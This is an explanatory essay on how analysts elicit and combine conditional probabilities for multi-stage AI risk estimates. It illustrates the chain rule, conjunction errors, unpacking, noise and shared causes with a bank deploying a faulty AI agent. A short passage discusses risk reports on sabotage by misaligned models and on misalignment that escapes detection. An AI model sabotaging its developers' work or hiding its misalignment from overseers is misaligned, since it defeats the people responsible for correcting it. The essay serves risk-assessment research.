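# Eliciting Conditional Probabilities for Multi-Stage AI Risk Estimates

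## Chained estimates and the probability rules behind them

An analyst makes a chained estimate of a final event's probability by dividing the route to the event into stages, judging how likely each stage is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these probabilities. Safety engineers in the nuclear industry have worked this way for decades. One of their standard tools, the event tree, starts from an initiating failure, such as a broken component, and branches into the events that might follow. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI harms such as large AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons built with a model's help, or the loss of human control over an AI system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is a well-known example.

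A pathway is an ordered set of events that leads from an AI system's fault, behaviour or misuse to a stated harm. Each event is a stage, defined so that one can tell whether it happened. The total is the probability that every stage happens.

Analysts go to this trouble because they have too few past events to count. An insurer who prices house fires can look up how many houses burned, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe that has never occurred. The record is thin even for lesser harms, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation that has run some of the largest exercises of this kind. They note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk, though this limit alone is not enough to estimate it.

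Experts often know the stages leading to a harm better than the harm itself. No bank has lost all its records to a runaway AI agent, but many bank staff have seen a monitoring system miss something or have tried and failed to restore a backup. Their opinions on those stages are useful, so analysts ask them about one stage at a time through elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Murray and colleagues see other benefits in splitting up the estimate. Experts who disagree about the total can find the stage where their estimates differ, and a safety team can look for the bottleneck, the stage where a countermeasure would block the whole pathway.

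### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Take a bank that is about to hand part of its account-keeping to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The harm is the permanent loss of customer records within the coming year. The pathway has three stages:

- S1: the bank puts a faulty agent to work.
- S2: its checks miss the first damage.
- S3: its backups fail.

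S2 and S3 are claims about the bank's defences, and they are true or false regardless of what the agent is like. S2 is the claim that the checks are too weak to catch this sort of damage, and S3 is the claim that the backups would not restore the records. Defined this way, both still have a meaning if no agent does any damage. We assume that each of the three stages has a probability of 0.20.

That 0.20 is a marginal probability, the probability of an event with no assumption about the other stages. Among 1,000 banks like this one, the agent would be faulty in 200, the checks too weak in 200, and the backups bad in 200. The three figures don't show how much these groups overlap.

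A conditional probability is the probability of an event, assuming that certain other events have happened. Analysts write the probability of S2 given S1 as P(S2 | S1). To find it, they leave out the 800 banks whose agents work properly and calculate what share of the 200 with a faulty agent have weak checks. That might be 40 of the 200, which is 0.20 again, or 150, which is 0.75. In symbols, P(S2 | S1) = P(S1 and S2) / P(S1).

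A joint probability is the probability that several events all happen, here the share of the 1,000 banks that have all three troubles at once. The total of a pathway is therefore a joint probability, and the chain rule gives it:

P(S1 and S2 and S3) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2)

This is always true. It makes no claim about banks, or about causes, and follows from the definition of conditional probability alone. Write each conditional term as a fraction and the middle parts cancel:

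P(S1) × [P(S1 and S2) / P(S1)] × [P(S1 and S2 and S3) / P(S1 and S2)] = P(S1 and S2 and S3)

The rule requires only that no condition have a probability of zero, since one cannot divide by zero. Applied to the 1,000 banks, it means selecting those with faulty agents, then those among them with weak checks, then those among the remainder with bad backups, and counting the banks that are left. Applying these steps in any other order, such as starting with the backups and ending with the agents, gives the same final count.

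A published formula for AI risk has exactly this form. Murray and colleagues quote it from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025):

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The last term is conditioned on misuse and can leave out the condition that the capability exists, because nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist. The same shortcut would be a mistake in the bank's case. Weak checks do not imply a faulty agent, so the question about backups has to state both conditions.

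Now multiply the three marginal probabilities: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 8 banks in 1,000. The arithmetic looks like the chain rule, but it has slipped in an assumption. It uses 0.20 for P(S2 | S1) and 0.20 again for P(S3 | S1 and S2), although the experts gave 0.20 for S2 and S3 with nothing assumed. The substitution is right only if the stages are independent, meaning that news of some of them would leave the probability of the others where it was. (Dependent stages could land on 0.008 by luck, if one conditional probability were too high and the other too low by the same factor. Nobody should plan on that.)

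The three marginals don't show how the stages are related, so they allow any joint probability from 0 to 0.20. If the same 200 banks have faulty agents, weak checks and bad backups, the joint probability is 0.20, which is 25 times the product of the marginals. If no bank has all three problems, it is 0. Checking the stages two at a time still leaves a range of possible values. If every pair of stages is independent, any two problems occur together in 40 banks out of 1,000. All three could then occur together in anywhere from 0 to 40 banks, so the joint probability could be as high as 0.04.

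### Coherence and calibration

Coherence is one of two standards that apply to the experts who supply the numbers. An expert's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. An expert who gives 0.20 for S1, 0.50 for S2 given S1, and 0.05 for both is incoherent, because the first two answers multiply to 0.10. The expert would have to change at least one of the three to be coherent, but the rules do not determine which.

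Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives a probability of 0.20 to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should happen.

A person can be coherent without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Someone who gives each of the bank's stages a probability of 0.01, insists that they are independent and reports a total of one in a million is coherent. But if one bank in five has bad backups, the same person is badly calibrated. A forecaster with a good record on single events may also give contradictory answers about combinations of events. Anyone running an elicitation can check coherence in an afternoon with a calculator, but checking calibration requires known outcomes. A harm without precedent has none, so the evidence has to come from how the same experts do on other questions.

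### Who wants the totals

Most users want a probability combined with the size of the harm, because a probability alone seldom settles a decision. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often something starts the sequence of events, the probability that the sequence then runs to its end, and the damage if it does. If losing its records would cost the bank 100 million euros, a total probability of 0.008 gives an expected loss for the year of 800,000 euros, which the bank might accept or insure against. A total of 0.20 gives an expected loss of 20 million. An error in the total produces a proportional error in the expected loss, on which the decision is based.

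Some industries already regulate by numbers like these. Murray and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 aircraft years. For AI, they have in mind statements such as 90% confidence that a model with a given test score will cause expected annual damage above a billion dollars. A government or developer could compare such an estimate with a limit set in advance. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) outline a possible division of work in which developers model the pathways, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with the level of risk that society has decided to tolerate.

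According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI companies' safety frameworks most commonly use a different measure, the capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers can at least begin to determine in a laboratory whether a model has that ability. A capability test does not measure how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards or how many would die. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

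The case for capability thresholds is that risk is hard to measure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to decide how much risk would be too much, use that decision to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. Even under this plan, somebody has to estimate the total risk, because without that estimate there is no principled way to set the capability thresholds.

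The same models can rate differently on the two yardsticks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered the models Anthropic had in July 2026 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. These findings are consistent because a capability can be one early stage of a pathway, and the pathway's total probability can stay low so long as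 the later stages are unlikely.

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to estimating risks. The Code is meant to help providers of the most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories first model each large-scale risk by "specifying pathways" through which it might come about, according to a passage of the Code quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range in euros. For the next step, the Code says that signatories must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definition. CSET, a policy research centre at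 Georgetown University, describes this step more strictly, as a comparison of the estimates with criteria fixed in advance.

Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a report every three to six months that assesses the overall level of risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers sabotage by misaligned models, meaning models whose workings depart from what their makers intended. The report splits each part of that risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to stop. This has the form of a chained estimate, but the entries are phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". There is no rule for multiplying phrases, so the result is also a phrase. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan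 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". An outsider cannot tell from this whether the risk doubled or rose twentyfold.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the three-way split an accounting identity, true enough "if you could measure these things". The remark applies to every chained estimate. The chain rule is always true, so it lends no support to the numbers people put into it. Those numbers need to be justified in some other way, and two requirements matter most.

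Each answer must assume that the earlier failures in the chain have happened. thezvi points out a possible lapse in the August report, which rates the harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as somewhat likely to be mitigated. He objects that such misalignment, if it exists, has already escaped detection, and a company that failed to detect it is unlikely to have stopped the harm. The bank's experts could make the same mistake. They need to estimate how good the backups are at a bank that has put a faulty agent to work and whose checks have missed the damage, and their 0.20 for backups in general is not that estimate.

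The expert must also be able to defend the product of the answers. If an expert's three answers multiply to 0.008, they imply that the bank has a 1 in 125 chance of losing its records this year. An expert who sees that figure and won't stand by it should go back and find the answer that was wrong.

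## How people misjudge joint and conditional probabilities

Suppose one of the bank's experts multiplies her three answers and gets 1 in 125, but feels that the probability of the whole sequence is closer to 1 in 20. The mistake could be in one of her stage answers, but it could just as well be in her feeling about the whole. Psychologists have studied both kinds of judgement for more than half a century and have found systematic errors in each.

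### The conjunction error

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is a conjunction error, also called the conjunction fallacy.

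Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller", even though it is less probable. When students ranked eight statements about Linda by how well she fitted each, their ranking almost perfectly matched another group's ranking by probability.

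The error was hard to eliminate. When the plain option was reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still made the error. When 60 people were asked which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% made it. Statistical training helped when the two statements were easy to compare, and only 36% of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses made the error. But when the statements were part of a longer list, doctoral students in decision science at Stanford erred about as often as beginners.

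The Linda problem relies on a description of personality, whereas the stages of a pathway are events that may cause one another. Causal links can also lead people to make the conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers removed the causal link by making the age that of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of 90 students made the error.

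The result closest to AI risk work comes from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, where Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension, and the geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the combined scenario more believable even though the added event made it less likely.

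Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. A panel rating an AI pathway also usually sees only one description, with whatever detail the analyst included, and has no less detailed version to compare it with.

### Is it only the wording?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, deny that most people who fail the Linda problem are reasoning badly. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible. Listeners assume that the description of Linda is relevant, so they choose a meaning that makes use of it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, of whom 15 made the conjunction error, and then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imagined foreigner. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who had made the error gave no mathematical paraphrase. However,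 the sample is tiny, and the students gave their paraphrases after answering. Someone who had judged by resemblance might well describe the task in nonmathematical terms afterwards.

One of the 1983 experiments avoids the disputed words. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered students $25 if the sequence they bet on turned up. The options were RGRRR, GRGRRR and a third sequence that few students chose. GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so RGRRR turns up whenever GRGRRR does. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on GRGRRR, which has a more natural-looking share of greens.

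Both sides agree that people make fewer errors when asked for counts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for the combination. When the questions instead asked how many of 100 men fit each description, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 explanation was that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think counts help mainly because "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable".

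Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, with Mellers acting as arbiter between the other two. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "friends and colleagues". In an earlier study of his, students estimated that 132 of 1,000 such women were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". He expected the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" also to remove the error of giving the combined description a higher number than bank tellers alone, while Kahneman expected the error to remain.

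Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 online participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a study with preregistered hypotheses. The average estimates for Linda, out of 100 people, were as follows.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
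|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one unrelated item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no unrelated items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five unrelated items, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, no unrelated items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig and Kahneman published in 2001 without agreeing, and each could point to a result that supported him. With Hertwig's phrase, students still made the error when they also rated unrelated occupations, but not when they rated the combination by itself. Kahneman suspected that people analyse an item shown alone but judge by likeness when they compare items. The 2021 replication used the lone-item design, in which Hertwig's prediction had come true, and this time the error appeared with both phrases, at about half a standard deviation. This is evidence against the idea that the word "and" causes the error.

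The same replication found no conjunction error for a second character, James, a bohemian dropout who might be a Republican and an artist. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The error seems real but dependent on the story, so a standard correction would not suit every pathway.

Some people misjudge joint probabilities even when they have all the numbers. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe a game in which a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag where 2 of the 10 chips are blue. A team of two wins only if one member draws blue from an identical bag and the other draws blue from a bag where 8 of the 10 chips are blue. The single player's chance is 0.20 and the team's is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, but in an earlier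 experiment that they cite, 29% of adults chose the team. In their own three studies, adults who made errors about chips also tended to make errors about personality sketches. Thinking aloud reduced the errors about people but not the errors about chips.

### Chains of "and" and lists of "or"

A pathway usually has more than two events in it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment on longer chains, in which people chose between bets on marbles:

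- Draw one red marble from a bag that is half red. The probability is 0.50.
- Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The probability is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.
- Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red. The probability is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52.

Most people preferred the seven-draw chain to the single draw, and the single draw to the "at least once" bet, choosing the less likely event both times. The bets appear to come from Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), which reports that people's estimates of a compound event's probability are biased towards the probability of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring. People start from the probability of one step, 0.90 or 0.10, and adjust too little.

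An expert who judges the bank's pathway as a whole might likewise start from 0.20, the figure for any one stage, and adjust down to 0.05. She would feel that she had made a large allowance for the other two stages, but 0.05 is still about six times 0.008, the product of the three stage probabilities.

An analyst who asks about harm by any route needs the probability that at least one pathway occurs. If the bank had ten independent pathways to losing its records, each with a probability of 0.008, that probability would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 0.077. Somebody who anchors on 0.008 will guess too low. The same person can therefore overestimate the probability of each pathway and underestimate the overall probability of harm. Tversky and Kahneman warned about complex systems such as nuclear reactors for this reason.

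Anchoring is probably not the whole explanation. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied the events, the causal links between them and the form of the answer, and concluded that people use different strategies for judging conjunctions. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, which violates the rules of probability just as the Linda answer does. Their results fit the idea that people average the two probabilities. Averaging 0.20 and 0.60 gives 0.40, which is too high for "A and B" and too low for "A or B". But averaging cannot explain every case. In one of the 1983 problems, about a student runner, 48% of 96 students rated a combination of two results above both of its parts, and an average never exceeds the larger of its inputs.

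### Support theory and unpacking

Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. A description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, its support, written s. The judged probability that A is true rather than its rival B is

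P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's main assumption concerns unpacking, which means replacing a broad description with a list of the ways it could come true. If A covers two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise its support, and judging each way separately and adding the results tends to raise it further. Suppose an expert's support is 2 for "the bank loses its records" and 98 for "the bank keeps its records". She will put the probability of loss at 2 / 100, or 2%. If the question is instead worded "loses its records through a faulty agent, ransomware, a fire or some other cause", the support might rise to 4 although nothing about the bank has changed, and her answer becomes 4 / 102, or 3.9%.

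The 1983 experiments had already shown an effect of this kind. Separate groups rated how likely different descriptions of Linda were, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Bank teller" received 3.3 and "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" received 3.9. Mentioning feminism raised the rating even though the two phrases describe exactly the same women.

Unpacking into alternatives has the opposite effect from multiplying many stages. An analyst who splits a harm into twenty pathways and adds up the answers will tend to report more risk than one who asks about the harm in a single phrase, and neither needs to have learned anything the other doesn't know. (What a list omits is also easy to overlook, a known trouble with engineers' fault trees.)

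### Conditional probabilities and their direction

A chained estimate spares experts from judging the overall probability directly, but it requires them to judge conditional probabilities, which people find harder than marginal or joint ones. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *In What Sense is P(A|B) P(B) = P(A,B)?*, showed 60 students in Adelaide computer images of 20 candies, red or blue, round or triangular, and asked them for marginal percentages (how many are red?), joint ones (how many are red and round?) and conditional ones (of the round ones, how many are red?). The typical error, converted back from the logarithms they report, was about 8 percentage points on conditional questions and 4 or 5 on the others.

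The students saw some sets of candies with both features at once, and other sets one feature at a time, with the colour or the shape hidden at first. Seeing the features one at a time led to smaller errors on all three kinds of question. Bruza and colleagues suggest that the extra step made people pay more attention. They found no clear benefit from asking questions in the order in which the students had learned the features.

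The title's question is whether a person's P(A | B) multiplied by their P(B) equals their P(A and B). Bruza and colleagues compared each answer with the candies shown, but did not test this product. The 1983 paper reviews earlier studies that did, and they mostly found that people rate "A and B" above the product of their own two answers. So the bank's expert, whose intuitive estimate of the joint probability is higher than the product of her other two estimates, is behaving as most people do.

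Part of the reason may be that a conditional probability influences people's estimate of the joint one. In the heart-attack survey, the students who made the error estimated that 45% of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had heart attacks. Since 45% is well below 59%, the students who erred had not simply answered the conditional question by mistake. Tversky and Kahneman think that the higher conditional figure comes to mind easily and raises the joint estimate.

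People also confuse P(A | B) with P(B | A), a mistake known as the inverse fallacy. In the example of the 1,000 banks, with the three stages independent, eight banks lose their records. All eight have bad backups, because the pathway requires them, so the probability of bad backups given a loss is 1. But 200 banks have bad backups and only 8 of them lose their records, so the probability of a loss given bad backups is 0.04. A chained estimate needs the probability of later events given earlier ones, but reports on past incidents start from the loss and work back, so they provide the reverse probability, which is near 1.

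The two conditional probabilities are related by P(A | B) / P(B | A) = P(A) / P(B), so if A is more probable than B, then A given B must be more probable than B given A. Tversky and Kahneman report that people break this rule when judging political events, and they connect such errors with causal reasoning. People find it easier to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause, and this ease affects their probability estimates.

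This can mislead an expert answering the bank's second question, which asks how likely weak checks are at a bank with a faulty agent. The agent did not weaken the checks, so an expert who looks for a causal effect will find none and may repeat her marginal figure of 0.20. She should instead treat the faulty agent as evidence about what sort of bank this is.

### An explanation from noise

Many of these errors could arise in someone whose reasoning follows the rules of probability but whose memory is unreliable. That is the idea behind a model known as probability theory plus noise. Suppose that a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting those in which the event happened, and that she misreads each case with probability d. If the true probability is p, her average estimate will be

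(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = p + d × (1 − 2p)

The second term is positive when p is below 0.50 and negative when p is above it, so noise pulls every estimate towards 0.50. With d = 0.10, a true probability of 0.20 becomes an estimate of 0.26, and a true probability of 0.90 becomes an estimate of 0.82.

Conjunction errors follow if estimates also scatter around their averages, as they will when a person recalls only a few cases. If "A and B" is nearly as probable as B, its estimate will often be higher by chance. This fits the drop in errors from Mr F. to Mr G. Most men who have had heart attacks are fairly old, so for Mr F. the combination is almost as probable as the heart attack alone. When the two events concern unrelated men, the combination is much less probable than the heart attack. Even the average estimates can be in the wrong order if people misread more when handling two events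 at once. For example, if B has a probability of 0.05 and a d of 0.10, and "A and B" has a probability of 0.04 and a d of 0.15, the average estimates are 0.14 for B and 0.178 for "A and B".

The model also reproduces unpacking, since each rare event judged separately gets its own upward push. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero. If d is the same for all four estimates, the pushes cancel, so the model makes the testable prediction that a person's estimates, combined in this way, should average zero even though each one is biased.

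In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman rejected the idea that people hold coherent beliefs blurred by error, and some of their results do not fit that model well. Noise can raise estimates of the seven-draw chain's probability from 0.48 towards 0.50 but never past it, yet most people preferred that chain to the even bet. The Istanbul forecasters typically gave answers below half a percent, which is hard to reconcile with a misreading rate of 10%. Noise probably explains much of the pull towards the middle, and persuasive stories probably account for much of the error about Linda and the invasion of Poland.

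### How far the results reach experts

Like the forecasters, the 103 internists whom Tversky and Kahneman tested on cases from their own field were professionals, and their medical knowledge did not prevent the same error. One case was a woman with a blood clot in the lung, for which shortness of breath is a typical symptom and partial paralysis a very unusual one. Across five such cases, the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more probable than the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time, on average. Of the 62 who were asked how they had read the question, 60 had understood it correctly.

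Most of the other evidence comes from students and lay volunteers, and it applies only partly to an expert panel. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the error, and they say that the rates don't show how common it is elsewhere. Their subjects also answered a questionnaire without any discussion. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted another 24 physicians with their answers in a group, the physicians were surprised and dismayed, and did not defend their answers. A panel that sees the bare event and the detailed pathway side by side, expressed as counts, should have an error rate below 91%.

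The evidence on conditional questions is weaker when applied to AI risk estimates. Bruza's students had just watched 20 candies go by, whereas experts have no past AI catastrophes to draw on. None of these experiments asked experts for a full chain of conditional probabilities and compared the product with their estimate of the joint probability.

### Judging the whole or multiplying the stages

People tend to overestimate the probability of a vivid pathway when they judge it as a whole. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage avoids this, but each estimate may be too close to the middle of the probability scale, and multiplication compounds these errors.

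An experiment in the 1973 paper shows how easily this drift occurs. One group gave figures for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each figure so that they thought the odds were 9 to 1 that it was too high, or 9 to 1 that it was too low. A second group saw the first group's typical figures and stated the odds themselves. Their median answer was 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75 rather than 0.90. Stage questions resemble the second group's task because the analyst names an event and the expert supplies a probability. Lack of knowledge adds to the drift. According to *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, people who know little about a situation tend to give equal chances to each possibility they have in mind, which for a yes-or-no stage means 0.50.

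Whether the drift makes the product too low depends on whether the true stage probabilities are above or below one half. The table applies the noise formula with d = 0.10 to independent stages.

| True stages | True total | Product of noisy stage answers | Noisy judgement of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.106 |
| Three at 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Seven at 0.90 | 0.478 | 0.249 | 0.483 |

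When the stages are unlikely, multiplying stage estimates and judging the whole chain directly both overstate the risk, and direct judgement does so far more. When the stages are likely, multiplying understates the risk, and the error grows with the number of stages. For seven stages with a probability of 0.90 each, multiplying gives about half the true total, while direct judgement is nearly right. Late stages are often likely, because a system in which several safeguards have already failed is probably in poor shape.

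Experts can also give probabilities that are too extreme. In *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, a review of methods for questioning experts, Renooij (2001) warns of overconfidence, especially with probabilities near 0% or 100%. If an expert gives 0.99 for a stage that should be 0.90, the product of the stage probabilities will be too high. Only her record on other questions can show whether her estimates tend to be too extreme or too close to the middle.

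If the bank expert's estimate of 1 in 125 is too low, noise is not the reason. Her three answers were each 0.20, and noise would have raised them because they are below one half. At d = 0.10, an answer of 0.20 implies a true figure of 0.125, and three of those multiply to about 1 in 500, which is lower still. She more likely reused her marginal figures for the checks and the backups.

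## What happens to the total when stages share a cause

Reusing the marginal figures would do no harm if faulty agents, weak checks and bad backups occurred independently, but in real banks they probably don't. A bank that deploys an agent without testing it probably hasn't tested its backups either. Haste or poor management could cause all three failings. A condition like this, which makes several stages more likely at once, is a shared cause.

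To see how much difference a shared cause can make, suppose that 80% of banks are careful and 20% are careless. Each stage has a probability of 0.10 at a careful bank and 0.60 at a careless one. Among banks of the same type, the stages are independent, so carelessness is the only thing that connects them. The expert can't tell which type of bank she is looking at.

### The bank example in full

Her marginal figure for any one stage is an average over the two types:

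0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20

So the experts' estimate of 0.20 was right for each stage alone. We can find the conditional probabilities by starting with the same 1,000 banks and removing those that escape each problem in turn.

| Banks left | Careful | Careless | All | Share careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Faulty agent | 80 | 120 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Faulty agent, weak checks | 8 | 72 | 80 | 0.90 |
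| Faulty agent, weak checks, bad backups | 0.8 | 43.2 | 44 | 0.98 |

Of the 200 banks with a faulty agent, 80 have weak checks, so P(S2 | S1) is 0.40. Of those 80, 44 also have bad backups, so P(S3 | S1 and S2) is 0.55. The chain rule gives the total:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.044

This is 5.5 times the 0.008 from multiplying the marginals. With 100 million euros at stake, the expected loss for the year rises from 800,000 euros to 4.4 million. The expert who calculated 1 in 125 felt that the answer was nearer 1 in 20, and her feeling was more accurate, since 0.044 is about 1 in 23. She may have sensed that a bank's problems occur together, or she may have been lucky, since people often overestimate the probability of a vivid sequence of events.

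The conditional figures rise because each failing is evidence about the bank. Forecasters often call it a success when a stage happens, however bad the news is for the people concerned, and every success here makes it more likely that the bank is careless. That likelihood starts at 0.20, rises to 0.60 after one success and reaches 0.90 after two. The probability of the next stage follows from it:

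- After one success: 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.40
- After two: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.55

The probability of weak checks cannot exceed 0.60 however many successes she imagines, because that is the probability at a bank she knows to be careless. It falls to 0.15 if she learns that a bank's agents work properly, because only 80 of those 800 banks are careless.

*Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018), a guide to questioning experts about connected uncertainties, defines two quantities as independent for an expert if learning one would not change her beliefs about the other. Whether the stages are dependent therefore varies with what the expert knows. An auditor who has spent a month inside the bank and knows it to be careful would treat the stages as independent and put the total at 0.10³, or 0.001. An auditor who knows it to be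 careless would also treat them as independent, but would put the total at 0.60³, or 0.216. The outsider's 0.044 is the average of those two figures, weighted by how common each type of bank is.

### Corrections that stop short

An expert who understands shared causes may still correct for them only partly, for example by conditioning each stage only on the one just before it. She asks how likely weak checks are given a faulty agent, and gets 0.40. Then she asks how likely bad backups are given weak checks, and gets 0.40 again, since any one failure is equally strong evidence about the bank. Her total is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.032, which is about a quarter too low because a faulty agent and weak checks together are stronger evidence about the bank than weak checks alone. A diagram with an arrow from each stage to the next encourages this mistake.

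She can also go wrong by conditioning on every earlier stage but adjusting too little. Suppose she moves only half the distance from her marginal figure each time, to 0.30 instead of 0.40 and to 0.375 instead of 0.55. Her total is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.375 = 0.0225, about half the correct figure. Each answer looks reasonable, and each is higher than the one before, as it should be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has accused forecasters of underreacting in this way to the successes they imagine.

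Ignoring a shared cause distorts the total much more in longer chains. The next table uses the same two types of bank and varies only the number of stages.

| Stages | Product of the marginals | Correct total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.0156 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0012 | about 12,000 |

Each extra stage multiplies the product of the marginals by 0.20, but it multiplies the correct total by nearly 0.60, because after a few stages hardly any careful banks are left. For a long chain, the correct total is about 0.20 × 0.60ⁿ, where n is the number of stages and 0.20 is the share of careless banks. Halving that share would halve the total. Ten minutes spent on how many banks are badly run may therefore improve the estimate more than an hour spent arguing about the backups.

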